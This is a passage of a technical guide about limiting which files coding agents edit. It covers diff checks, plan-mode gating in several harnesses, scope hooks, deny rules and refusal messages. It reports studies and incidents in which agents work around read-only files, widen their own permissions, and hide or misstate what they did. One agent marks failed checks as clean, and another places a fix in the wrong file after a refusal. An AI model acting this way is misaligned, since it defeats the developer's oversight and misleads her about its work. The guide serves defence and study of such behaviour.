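Wang and colleagues say that the write prefixes are not a sandbox. Their OpenCode plugin enforces the prefixes on file tools, but a shell command can write anywhere. Their comparisons don't test the prefixes separately, so the results don't show how many edits the prefixes prevented. The experiments also used cooperative models, so they didn't test a planner that tries to deceive the checker.

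### Comparing the finished diff with the list

The same list is useful again when the agent has finished. A script can compare it with the files that changed and block the merge if any are outside:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
scope="$HOME/.task-scope"
[ -r "$scope" ] || exit 1
changed=$(git diff --name-only --no-renames main...HEAD) || exit 1
outside=$(grep -vxFf "$scope" <<< "$changed")
if [ -n "$outside" ]; then
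  printf 'Outside the task scope:\n%s\n' "$outside" >&2
  exit 1
fi
```

`main...HEAD` selects everything committed on the branch since it left `main`. Without `--no-renames`, Git may show a moved file only under its new name, which would hide the removal of a file outside the scope. The script stops with an error if it can't read the list or the history, so a broken setup doesn't look like a clean result. Before anything is committed, `git status` is the better command because plain `git diff` leaves out untracked files.

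The check catches a rewrite of `format.py` even when it was made by a formatter, an MCP server or a command approved to run outside the sandbox. It can also fail when `test_parse.py` is missing from the changed files, which enforces the required role from the Boundary Contracts. No limit on editing can enforce that role.

A check of which files the agent changed should use Git rather than the harness's own display. In *Codex shows no diffs when files edited by python script*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that Codex displayed no changes after a script edited some files. The advice in reply was to look at `git status` and `git diff`.

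If the check runs on a server, the team has to store the list and the script where the agent can't change them. Otherwise, the agent could pass the check by adding a line. And since the check comes last, it can't save the time the agent spent on unwanted work.

The check misses files that Git ignores. Most projects tell Git to ignore installed packages, build output and local settings, so changes to them don't appear in the diff. The check would therefore miss OpenAI's example of malicious code in an installed package. If the package is the code formatter Prettier and the developer's editor runs it whenever she saves a file, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

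A well-meaning agent could cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the shop installs its Python packages in `.venv`, inside the repository, and the agent gets a time-zone test to pass by editing a library there. The diff looks clean and the tests pass on the developer's machine, but they fail for a colleague who has the original library. Running the tests on a fresh installation before merging would expose the problem. The developer can prevent the edit by making `.venv` read-only in the sandbox.

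She can also record the state of the ignored files before the agent starts. On Linux, this command stores a fingerprint of each file in `.venv`:

```bash
find .venv -type f ! -name '*.pyc' -exec sha256sum {} + | sort > ~/venv-before
```

After the run, the developer repeats the command with a different output file and compares the two output files. Some containment tools also compare the project before and after a run. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a run after which the tool listed one new file in the project and no other changes. Before relying on such a list, a developer should change a file in an ignored directory herself and check whether the tool reports it.

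## Requiring an approved plan before any edit

In plan mode, a person reviews a proposal instead of the finished diff, and must approve it before the agent edits anything. If the plan mentions rewriting `strip_ordinal()`, the developer can object before it happens, whereas a list of permitted files would not give her that chance. But approval usually determines only when editing can begin. Most harnesses don't then restrict the agent to the files named in the plan.

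### From the request to the approval

In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer presses Shift+Tab until the status bar shows plan mode, types `/plan` in front of a single request, or starts the program with `claude --permission-mode plan`.
2. The agent reads files and runs commands to explore the repository.
3. It writes a plan, and Claude Code shows it to the developer.
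4. The developer approves the plan and continues in auto mode, approves it but reviews each edit, or keeps planning and explains what to change.
5. Approval ends plan mode, and the agent starts editing.

At step 4, Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor, so she can correct a line herself instead of describing the correction. Shift+Tab, which normally changes the mode, approves the plan at this point. To leave plan mode without approving, she has to press Esc first.

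Plan review works differently in other harnesses. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, Grok Build lets the user comment on single lines of the plan, and the review screen appears even in modes that otherwise approve everything. In UCSB Library's *Planning*, a workshop on OpenCode, the user presses Tab to switch from planning to building and then tells the agent to go ahead, so the switch isn't tied to any particular plan.

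### A plan that a reviewer can check

Vendors design their plans mainly to explain an approach. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a typical plan from the company's coding tool, CoCo Desktop, with the agent's findings, three to eight steps, a way to verify the work, and the three to five most important files. A reviewer can judge the design from this, but can't tell whether the agent will leave `format.py` alone. For that, the plan has to name every file the agent will change and give a reason for each.

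In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a Claude Code workflow whose plans include a map of the files, a list of side effects, and a separate check for every step. A second agent reviewed the plans against a fixed list of defects. On first reading, it found faults serious enough to block three of the four plans. The fault it cited most often was a step without a check.

For the shop's bug fix, a plan that a person can review in a minute might look like this:

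```markdown
# Accept time zones in parse_date()

parse_date() will always return a time with a zone.
Question: should text without a zone count as UTC or as shop time?

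## Files to change
- `src/dates/parse.py`: only `parse_date()`, not `strip_ordinal()`
- `tests/dates/test_parse.py`: new test for "2026-03-01 09:00+02:00"
- `src/orders/export.py`: give the cutoff a zone, because the export
  compares it with a time from `parse_date()`

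## Files to leave alone
- Everything else, including `src/dates/format.py` and `README.md`

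## Tests
- After the first edit: `pytest tests/dates`
- At the end: the whole suite, including the order export
```

Some evidence supports writing the section on files to leave alone, even though it may seem redundant. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, worked through two versions of 76 harmless scenarios. The agent never acted outside the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, but it did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

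The question at the top concerns a choice inside `parse_date()`, where a path limit has no effect. If the agent picked UTC without asking, the tests might pass even though the shop's opening hours were wrong by an hour or two. A plan can reveal this kind of ambiguity, and UCSB Library advises reviewers to check whether the plan resolves ambiguities in the request the way they expected.

The third file is the hardest to get right, because the export test still passes while the agent is planning. The agent has to find the problem by following the value that the function returns:

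1. Search for every call, with `git grep -nw parse_date`.
2. Write down what will change for the callers. Here, the returned time gains a zone.
3. In each caller, look for places where that time meets another one, in a comparison or a subtraction.
4. Test the suspicion without touching the repository.

For the last step, one command is enough:

```bash
python3 -c 'from datetime import datetime as d, timezone as z
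d.now(z.utc) < d(2026, 3, 1)'
```

The export would fail with Python's error "can't compare offset-naive and offset-aware datetimes". An agent that stops after the first step may well mark `export.py` as a file to leave alone, as the sample contract did. A reviewer who knows the code can catch this by asking where the changed value goes next. If reading the code doesn't make this clear, the agent can try the fix in a throwaway copy of the repository under `/tmp` and see which tests fail before writing its plan.

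### How firmly harnesses block edits during planning

The weakest form of plan mode only instructs the agent not to edit files. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher described Claude Code as it worked in December 2025. The model was told in recurring prompts that it was in a read-only phase, but the editing tools were still available, and the agent apparently used one of them to write its plan to a Markdown file in a separate folder. As far as he could tell, nothing else enforced the restriction.

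According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where `bypassPermissions` mode is available. The flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` makes that mode available without turning it on, so a developer who starts every session with the flag loses the block even if she never uses the mode.

Shell commands follow different rules. Where auto mode is available, the classifier reviews them during planning by default. Its standard rules permit local file operations in the working directory, so it might let a formatter run. If `useAutoModeDuringPlan` is off, Claude Code prompts the user to approve every command outside a built-in read-only set.

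Gemini CLI, Google's terminal harness, limits the agent to a subset of its tools while it plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). The agent can read, search and question the user, but it cannot modify any file except its own plans. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, also rejects every tool outside a short list in plan mode. That list excludes the shell by default, because plan mode allows or rejects tools by name and can't separate shell commands that read from those that write. The agent writes its plan through a dedicated tool, so the general file-writing tool can stay blocked.

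OpenCode blocks the editing tools but leaves the shell open. According to AgentScope, OpenCode relies on the prompt to keep shell commands read-only. OpenCode's policy table is consistent with this, since the entry for the planning agent denies edits outside a plan folder and adds no limit on the shell. xAI warns of the same gap in Grok Build, where a command can still write to a file by redirecting its output.

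Subagents can also get around the planning restriction. An agent can often start these to work on part of the task in a separate conversation. In Grok Build and AgentScope, they do not inherit the restriction, so a subagent started for research could edit `format.py` while the main agent is still planning.

An operating-system limit also applies to shell commands. OpenAI advises Codex users who want to plan without making changes to switch to `read-only` mode with the `/permissions` command. The limit is firm only if the approval policy is `never`.

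| Harness | Editing tools while planning | Shell while planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Blocked, except where bypass mode is available | Classifier or user reviews commands |
| Gemini CLI | Own plan files only | Read-only tools only |
| AgentScope | Plan-writing tool only | Off by default |
| OpenCode | Plan folder only | Open |
| Grok Build | Plan file only | Follows the session's permission mode |
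| Codex in `read-only` mode | Sandbox refuses writes | Sandbox refuses writes |

Removing shell access is the simplest way to keep the planning phase read-only, but it probably makes the plan worse. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 recorded runs of the model Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified. In the runs that reached a source edit, the median first edit came 60% of the way through. Before the first edit, the agents ran commands more often than they did anything else, largely to reproduce the bug and test their ideas, which they couldn't have done without a shell.

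A better arrangement lets the agent run what it likes while the repository stays read-only and `/tmp` stays writable. In Codex, a permission profile for planning needs only a few lines:

```toml
[permissions.plan-only]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.plan-only.filesystem]
":tmpdir" = "write"
":slash_tmp" = "write"
```

### What approval unlocks

If the developer approves the plan above and chooses to continue in auto mode, Claude Code leaves plan mode and permits edits anywhere in the working directory without asking. The agent can then tidy `format.py`, even though the plan lists it as a file to leave alone.

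Snowflake describes the same arrangement more openly. The Build button returns CoCo Desktop to its ordinary mode, which has full access to the project, and attaches the plan as context. When plan mode ends in Grok Build, any automatic approval the user had turned on before planning comes back. The documentation for these three harnesses describes approval as a change of mode and describes no later check of edits against the plan's list of files.

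The plan still has some influence because the model reads it, but how much is uncertain. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research harness, with four models. The usual plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction, while Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added a lot of other work. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps reduced violations. These plans named phases of work rather than files, and the models are fairly old, but the results give little reason to expect an approved plan alone to restrict what an agent does.

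Long planning conversations add to the problem because rejected ideas stay in the context along with approved ones. UCSB Library suggests having the agent write the plan to a file, then starting a fresh session from that file.

A developer might tell the agent to "edit only the three files in the plan". In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier treats such a boundary as a reason to block an action. But edits in the working directory never reach the classifier, so it could block a formatter run in the shell but not edits made there with the editing tool. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code doesn't store these boundaries as rules, and that one can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. It recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

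The option to approve the plan and review each edit comes closest to making the approval binding, because the developer sees every call to the editing tool and can compare it with the plan. The drawback is that the developer gets a prompt for each call.

### Turning the approved list into a scope

The plan contains a list of files, and the task-scope hook described earlier needs one. If every plan uses the same heading and puts each path in backticks at the start of its line, as the example does, one command converts it. The developer opens the plan with Ctrl+G, saves a copy as `~/plan.md`, and runs this in a second terminal before she approves:

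```bash
sed -n '/^## Files to change/,/^## /s/^- `\([^`]*\)`.*/\1/p' \
  ~/plan.md > ~/.task-scope
cat ~/.task-scope
```

The output should contain only the three paths. After approval, the hook blocks edits to `format.py` or `README.md` in any session mode.

The hook needs one change. If Claude Code still writes its plan with an ordinary editing tool, as Ronacher found, the hook would refuse the plan file too. This line, placed after the one that sets `FILE`, lets it through:

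```bash
case "$FILE" in "$HOME"/.claude/plans/*) exit 0 ;; esac
```

The hook then also strengthens the planning phase by refusing every other edit until the developer creates the list, `~/.task-scope`. Anthropic's order of checks puts hooks before the permission mode, so this block should hold even in a session where bypass mode is available. A list left over from the previous task would lift the block.

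In Codex, the developer can end the planning session and start another under a profile that marks the three paths as `write`, with the usual doubt about rules for single files. OpenCode attaches rules to each agent, and later rules override earlier ones, so an allowlist for its building agent is short:

```json
{
  "$schema": "https://opencode.ai/config.json",
  "agents": {
    "build": {
      "permissions": [
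        { "action": "edit", "resource": "*", "effect": "deny" },
        { "action": "edit", "resource": "src/dates/parse.py", "effect": "allow" },
        { "action": "edit", "resource": "tests/dates/test_parse.py", "effect": "allow" },
        { "action": "edit", "resource": "src/orders/export.py", "effect": "allow" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The shell still needs a limit of its own.

In a book revision that Abdo and Brom studied, the main agent asked the book's two authors whether to keep or replace a chapter's figures. They answered with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to the list they had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and sent them off within two minutes, without asking. The authors later ordered it to reverse the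 replacement. If the approved list had been a file that only the authors could change, the agent would have had to ask them again.

The hook can't enforce the plan's restriction to one function in `parse.py`, so the developer still has to look for `strip_ordinal()` in the diff.

### Evidence that planning helps

No published experiment appears to have compared how many unrequested edits agents make with and without a human-approved plan. Some of the available studies test plans with no human involved, and the rest observe people but have no comparison group.

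Patel, Tan and colleagues ran the largest test of planning just before the first edit. Their system, PAUSE, intercepts the agent's first request to edit a source file and sends the record of its investigation to a separate planning model. It then adds the plan to the conversation, and the agent continues. With Qwen3-Coder as the agent and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the agent solved 65.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 50.2%. On a second benchmark covering nine programming languages, it solved 43.0%, up from 28.3%.

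Most of that gain seems to come from the stronger model. In another experiment, the researchers took failed runs, restored each to a point before its first edit and let it continue with different kinds of help.

| Help before the first edit | Qwen3-Coder, 223 failed runs | Devstral-small, 174 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 solved | 14 solved |
| A prompt to reconsider | 13 | 17 |
| Plan from the agent's own model | 12 | 20 |
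| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

The third row is closest to an ordinary plan mode, where the same model often plans and edits. In that row, planning did little better than just continuing. This was a hard test for planning, because the model had already failed in these runs and no person corrected the plans. But the result suggests that the benefit depends on what someone or something adds to the plan, and a developer who knows about the cutoff in `export.py` could add a lot.

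A poor plan can make an agent's results worse. The researchers also resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when resumed without a plan, ten with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 with plans from a weaker model. Liu and colleagues found that agents solved more issues with the standard four-phase plan but did worse with a bad plan than with none. Adding extra phases early on, even sensible ones, could also lower the results.

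The gate may also miss the first edit because it covers only the editing tools. *Before the First Edit?* (Varun, 2026) examined the public records of PAUSE and found a plan in 260 of the 500 runs with one harness, Pi, where agents could also edit through the shell. How many of the other 240 runs bypassed the gate cannot be determined from those records. In Varun's own experiment, 15 of 76 runs changed Python source. The plan came before the first change in all 15, but all those changes were made with an editing tool. Varun states that his data do not show that planning produces more correct repairs.

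Abdo and Brom's study comes closest to examining human approval. They used their own workflow on nine pieces of work in seven projects, including Python programs, a numerical solver and several books. A person approved a specification, a plan and a task list, and every task listed the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory.

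It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synced files with the cloud, and three from changes the main agent made outside any task, mostly at the authors' request. One came from a build command whose output was not listed in the task. Only one came from the agent that carried out the tasks, which had run an unrequested syntax check and left cache files behind.

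That count is low, but it can't be credited to the plans because the researchers never ran the same work without them. The main agent also kept the records itself. It marked some checks as clean when they contained undeclared changes, and once tried to rewrite a failed verdict as a pass. The inventory compared whole files, so it could miss unrequested changes within a file that the task had opened. The researchers mention that in one project the executing agent refactored code nobody had asked it to change. The checks flagged no such edit, so it was presumably in a file of this kind, as with `strip_ordinal()`.

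### When a plan isn't worth its time

Vendors advise against planning every task. xAI recommends skipping the plan for obvious bug fixes, renames, formatting and changes with only one sensible approach. Snowflake suggests starting work immediately on a bug with a clear error message or on a single new function, but planning first for a refactoring with unclear dependencies or a feature that spans several files.

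By both standards, the shop's developer should skip the plan, because the error message is clear and she can name the function. But a plan for this task could reveal a third file. The vendors' advice addresses the risk of choosing a bad design. To keep an agent within its task, it is more useful to ask whether the change alters what other code receives. A fix that leaves the function's results alone for existing callers will probably stay in one file, and reading its diff takes no longer than reading a plan. If the fix changes a return value or an error that callers depend on, a short plan is worth requesting even when the bug is obvious.

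The plan also has to be short enough to read. Users already accept most approval prompts, and a plan is a longer prompt with more to overlook. According to the planning instructions that Ronacher quoted from Claude Code, a plan should be "concise enough to scan quickly". That is difficult for larger jobs. Two book revisions in Abdo and Brom's study had lists of 152 and 202 tasks, too many to review carefully in one sitting.

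The same study offers weak evidence that people reject less when they approve things in bulk. At the end of one project, the agent proposed eight notes for the project's permanent memory, one at a time, and the authors refused five. At the end of another, they approved all the proposed notes at once. The second set may simply have been better, but the contrast is a reason to approve a large plan in parts.

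If a plan is of ordinary length, the developer can compare the list of files with what she expected before she reads the agent's reasons. An unexpected file is either one the task turns out to need, like `export.py`, or the start of a change the task doesn't need, and the reason beside it should show which. If the list doesn't fit on one screen, she can ask the agent to split the task, then approve only the first part.

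## What agents do when an edit is refused

When a harness refuses an edit, the agent has to decide how to continue the task. Suppose the shop's developer skipped the plan and listed only `parse.py` and `test_parse.py` as editable. The agent repairs `parse_date()`, the order export test fails, and the hook refuses the edit to `export.py` that would make the test pass. The agent can respond in five main ways, and each leaves a different trace in the session log and the diff.

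| Response | Session log after the refusal | Finished diff |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports | A final message that names `export.py` | Two allowed files, export test still failing |
| Asks for a wider scope | A question to the developer | `export.py` as well, if she agrees |
| Puts the fix in an allowed file | Another edit to `parse.py` | Two allowed files, all tests passing |
| Tries another tool | A different kind of call aimed at `export.py` | `export.py` changed, unless another limit blocks it |
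| Changes the rule | An edit to a settings file or the scope list, then a second attempt | `export.py` changed, and the rule change only if Git tracks that file |

If the agent stops or asks, the developer decides whether the task needs `export.py`. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewing agent denied seven. The main agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask in three. But "safer" here refers to security, and a secure alternative can still put code in the wrong place.

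### A fix in the wrong file

An agent can respect the boundary and make the code worse. If it can't edit `export.py`, it can still get the export test to pass by removing the time zone inside `parse_date()`:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    value = datetime.fromisoformat(text)
    # The order export can't compare times that have a zone.
    return value.replace(tzinfo=None)
```

The function now accepts "2026-03-01 09:00+02:00", as the developer asked, but it discards the offset and returns 09:00. Suppose the shop's clock is one hour ahead of UTC and the export's cutoff is 08:30. An order with this timestamp came in at 08:00 shop time, before the cutoff, but the program compares 09:00 with 08:30 and treats the order as late, whereas the old code would have raised an error.

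This patch would probably pass all the automatic checks described so far. Both changed files are on the list, and the tests pass if the agent's new test expects 09:00 without a zone. Goel and colleagues' revert-and-retest method would count the code as needed, because a test fails without it. The best clue is in the log, where the refusal for `export.py` comes just before the edit. When a test passes after a refusal, the developer should read what the agent changed in between.

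*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a similar case. The model Kimi K3 first tried to unlock a read-only file. It then reread a project rule against editing such files, left the file alone and put the new display logic in a writable file, `dashboard.go`. Only someone who knows the project could tell whether the logic belonged in that file.

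In the shop's case, the developer's list caused the misplaced fix, since an agent allowed to edit `export.py` would have had no reason to write it. A scope that is too narrow can therefore do more harm than just making the task fail, because a developer can at least see a failure.

### How often agents work around a locked file

Lim and Neo took 100 real Claude Code sessions from public repositories and cut each one off partway. The model under test then continued the session as the agent, while a second model wrote the user's messages and made up the tool results. In one scenario, the task required changing a particular file, but trying to write to it returned a read-only error.

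When the project had no stated policy on read-only files, the three models tried to make the file writable or change it another way in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. They tended to describe the error as an obstacle or something to fix. This supports the earlier concern that an agent could mistake a sandbox's error message for a system fault.

Lim and Neo then repeated the runs with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to do either, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it had to work around it.

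An agent's own commentary can mislead someone skimming the log. In one run without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had locked the file deliberately, but it described each step of unlocking it as a routine permission repair. It then continued for sixty more messages without telling the user or restoring the lock.

The tool results were invented, so these rates measure what the models tried, not whether it would have worked. The locked file was also essential to the task, which makes the scenario more like the refusal of `export.py` than that of `README.md`. An agent presumably has less reason to persist when the edit would only tidy a file, but Lim and Neo didn't test that.

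Other evidence suggests that determined evasion is much less common in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions by the research lab Transluce, found that agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable, since many of the sessions may not have involved a refusal.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) placed a simple filter between three coding agents and a mock web service to block and log forbidden requests. The agents tried to get past the filter in 5 of 90 steps, and it blocked all 11 requests they made. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. These boundaries protected services rather than files, but the result shows that the rate of attempts depends heavily on the situation.

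### Agents that widen their own limits

An agent that can write to its own settings may change a limit instead of working around it. Hossain and Mahmud studied this in Dispach, a harness for general-purpose agents, in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026). Their study began with an incident in which a user wanted a new file in the home directory, where the agent had no write access. The agent gave itself access to the whole directory and created the file, although nobody had asked it to widen its permissions.

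Dispach keeps an agent's whole configuration in one file. A tool called `config_set` changes one field of that file and saves it without asking the user to confirm. Some fields grant abilities, such as a new tool, and others set the agent's limits. The researchers protected six of the limits:

- the directories where the agent may write
- the people who may send it messages
- the network address on which it accepts connections
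- the setting that authenticates callers
- the list of forbidden commands
- the gate that blocks writes after the agent has read untrusted content

They then wrote eighteen requests. Six were indirect, asking for an outcome that the agent could reach most easily by widening a limit. In one, for example, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. Six were direct and named the protected change. The last six were controls that asked for legitimate changes, to check that the protection didn't block them. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings.

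The researchers compared three prohibitions in the agent's instructions with a check inside `config_set` that blocked writes to the protected fields. One prohibition named the six fields, one described the six forbidden effects, and one did both. They tested the check with tool descriptions that named the protected fields and with descriptions that didn't mention them.

For each run, Hossain and Mahmud recorded attempted writes from the tool's arguments and saved writes from the file itself. They didn't rely on the agent's reply. In one run, the agent switched off the gate and then told the user it couldn't do so. The table gives the results for their main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

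| Protection | Indirect requests: attempted / saved | Direct requests: attempted / saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 8 of 36 | 17 / 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 / 10 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 / 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 / 3 of 18 | 1 / 1 of 18 |
| Check, fields not named | 3 / 0 of 36 | 23 / 0 of 36 |
| Check, fields named | 0 / 0 of 35 | 25 / 0 of 36 |

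Without protection, the model saved a protected setting on 25 of 72 requests. A prompt that named the protected fields stopped every request that used those names, but had no effect when the user described only a goal. A prompt that described effects mainly stopped the requests that described a goal. Combining the two prompts reduced the saved writes but did not eliminate them.

The main model and a much smaller one tried to write to a protected file in 65 of 167 cases, and the check blocked every attempt. The code guaranteed that outcome, so the number of attempts is more informative. In a shorter trial, two Claude models made 15 attempts in 24 cases, and again nothing was saved.

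The study is weaker evidence about agents that defy their users. The agents had permission to change settings, and Hossain and Mahmud describe the indirect writes as compliance rather than initiative. In preliminary runs without that permission, the model changed nothing. The original incident didn't recur either, since the request to create a file produced no saved write in 24 passes with the main model. The researchers also used only six wordings for each type of request. In addition, a defect in Dispach put the user's message in the wrong place after the first model call of each turn.

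The check covers only one tool, so an agent with a shell can still edit the configuration file directly. The check also lets the agent enable a shell, because that counts as an ability. In all five valid passes of one follow-up request, the agent enabled the shell after the user demanded an end to refusals. Like a path rule on an editing tool, the check can be bypassed through a shell, so it needs a sandbox as well.

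### Keeping the policy files out of reach

The shop has several files that an agent could edit to lift its own limits: the settings and hook scripts in `.claude`, the developer's personal settings, and `~/.task-scope`. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI red team, advises blocking every write to an agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. The harness shouldn't give the user the option to approve such a write, and the user should make any change by hand.

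NVIDIA is mainly concerned about attackers, who could use an altered hook or MCP configuration to get around the sandbox. If the altered configuration reaches the repository, it can also affect everyone who clones the project. The Dispach incident is a reason to follow the same advice even when no attacker is involved.

Codex already keeps its project settings read-only, as described earlier. Claude Code gives its protected paths special treatment, but according to Anthropic, `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompts even for writes to `.git` and `.claude`. Deny rules still apply in that mode, so the developer can add these to the project's settings:

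```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/.claude/**)",
      "Edit(~/.claude/settings.json)",
      "Edit(~/.task-scope)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The second rule names a single file because Claude Code may need to write its plans elsewhere in `~/.claude`. When the sandbox is on, the rules also apply to shell commands. The developer can still widen the scope from her own terminal, as she did when she added `export.py`, but the agent has to ask her to do it.

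In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier also blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default. The classifier can misjudge an edit, however, and a deny rule on the settings files would rarely get in the way, because few coding tasks need to edit them.

Whether to let agents edit instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` is harder to decide. NVIDIA wants agents blocked from editing them too, because text in them can shape every later session. But that would stop a team's agent from keeping useful project notes there. If Git tracks the file, a reviewer can at least see each change before merging it.

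### Writing a useful refusal

When a reviewing model blocks an action, Codex and Claude Code both send the agent guidance along with the refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex returns the reviewer's reason and tells the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask. Claude Code tells the model to respect the boundary in good faith. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its explanations of blocked actions often let the agent narrow the action or avoid the risky step.

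A custom hook returns only what its author wrote. The task-scope hook shown earlier told the agent to say why it needed the file, but didn't tell it to stop. A better message replaces the `echo` line:

```bash
cat >&2 <<EOF
Blocked on purpose: ${REL:-this file} is outside the scope of this task.
Do not make the change with another tool or move it to another file.
If the task needs this file, stop, say which test fails without it,
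and ask the developer to add it to the scope.
EOF
```

The second line is meant to prevent both a workaround and a misplaced fix. Lim and Neo's rule only forbade editing read-only files and changing their permissions, so Kimi K3 could move its change to `dashboard.go` without breaking the rule. Asking for a failing test gives the developer a reason she can check. For an unattended job, the last line should tell the agent to end the run and report the file, because nobody is there to answer.

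Refusing an edit when the agent tries to make it also avoids part of the vocabulary problem that Hossain and Mahmud found. Whoever writes a prompt instruction has to anticipate how users will phrase their requests, but a refusal comes after the agent has named the file it wants to change. Hossain and Mahmud's refusal messages gave the reason in plain language, for example "widening where you may write is not yours to do". In one trial, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed the explanation on to the user and ended with "so I stopped there".

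For sandbox refusals, the developer can put the same guidance in the project's instruction file and add that read-only errors in this repository are deliberate. Explicitly telling the agent to ask a question is especially important in auto mode because, according to Anthropic, that mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. Claude still asks when the prompt explicitly relies on it.

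The message should also name the exact path that caused the refusal. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of work with a deny list that blocked reads of private code. In 54 of them, the harness refused a chain of commands because of one part. An agent that doesn't know which part caused the refusal may abandon permitted work or try the wrong change.

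Some agents keep trying even when the refusal message is clear, which uses up tokens. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. These limits count decisions by the reviewing models, so they may not count refusals by a team's own hook.

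If a developer thinks Codex was wrong to deny an action, she can use `/approve` to permit one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes her approval into account but can deny the action again. OpenAI says the approval doesn't extend to similar actions later.

### Counting attempts as well as changes

A clean diff could mean that the limit stopped every unwanted edit, or that the agent never tried to make one. Hossain and Mahmud had this problem with another Dispach test, in which agents read six hostile web pages. No harmful action went through, but the agents hadn't attempted any, so the test couldn't show whether the protection worked.

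The task-scope hook can record its refusals with one more line, placed just before the message:

```bash
echo "$(date +%FT%T) ${REL:-unknown}" >> "$HOME/.task-refusals"
```

The developer can then compare this record with the check of the finished diff:

| Refusals recorded | No files changed outside the scope | Files changed outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent didn't test the limit | A change bypassed the hook, perhaps through a formatter |
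| Some | The limit held, but there may be a misplaced fix | The agent may have found another route after a refusal |

A list of the refused paths is more useful than a count of refusals. A refused edit to `README.md` was probably a collateral change, while a refused edit to `export.py` suggests that the scope is too narrow. The list also shows some of the files that an unrestricted agent would have edited, which the developer can't otherwise see. It is incomplete, because an agent may change its approach after the first refusal and never attempt the later edits.

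If a limit has no log, its refusals can be counted from the session transcripts. Roy searched the transcripts for the harness's refusal message and counted each tool call once, so retries added to the total but duplicate transcripts didn't. Sandbox refusals are harder to find this way because they appear as ordinary program errors, which some programs hide.

Counting the runs with at least one refusal, separately from the total number of refusals, also helps because one agent that keeps retrying can inflate the total. Dhuri's 11 blocked requests came from only five steps. A high count also doesn't prove that the limit is well placed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes one company's team as finding a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect. Someone would have to read the denials to learn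 how many stopped an edit like the one to `README.md` and how many stopped an edit like the one to `export.py`.

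## What the limits cost in failed tasks, tokens and interruptions

Even when a limit on edits works as intended, the agent may fail a task it would otherwise have finished or use more tokens to reach the same result, and a developer may have to stop her own work to answer a question. Researchers have measured failures and tokens mainly for broad limits on a whole machine. They have less evidence on narrow lists of files, but it suggests that a list can cause serious problems when it omits something the task needs.

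### Twelve agents on a locked-down machine

The most detailed measurements come from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. They ran twelve pairs of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling old software or recovering lost changes in Git. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, sets up the machine at one of three levels:

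- At the control level, the agent runs as root, the administrator account, with an open network and a writable disk.
- At the non-root level, it runs under an ordinary user account, with nothing else changed.
- The strictest level draws on security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. It also limits the network to a fixed list of sites, makes the system directories and most of the home directory read-only, and closes the remaining routes to administrator rights.

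Each pair attempted each task three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 runs. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out from ordinary error messages.

All twelve pairs solved fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level than at the control level. The table shows five of them, including the extremes on both measures.

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, strictest | Change in cost |
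|---|---|---|---|
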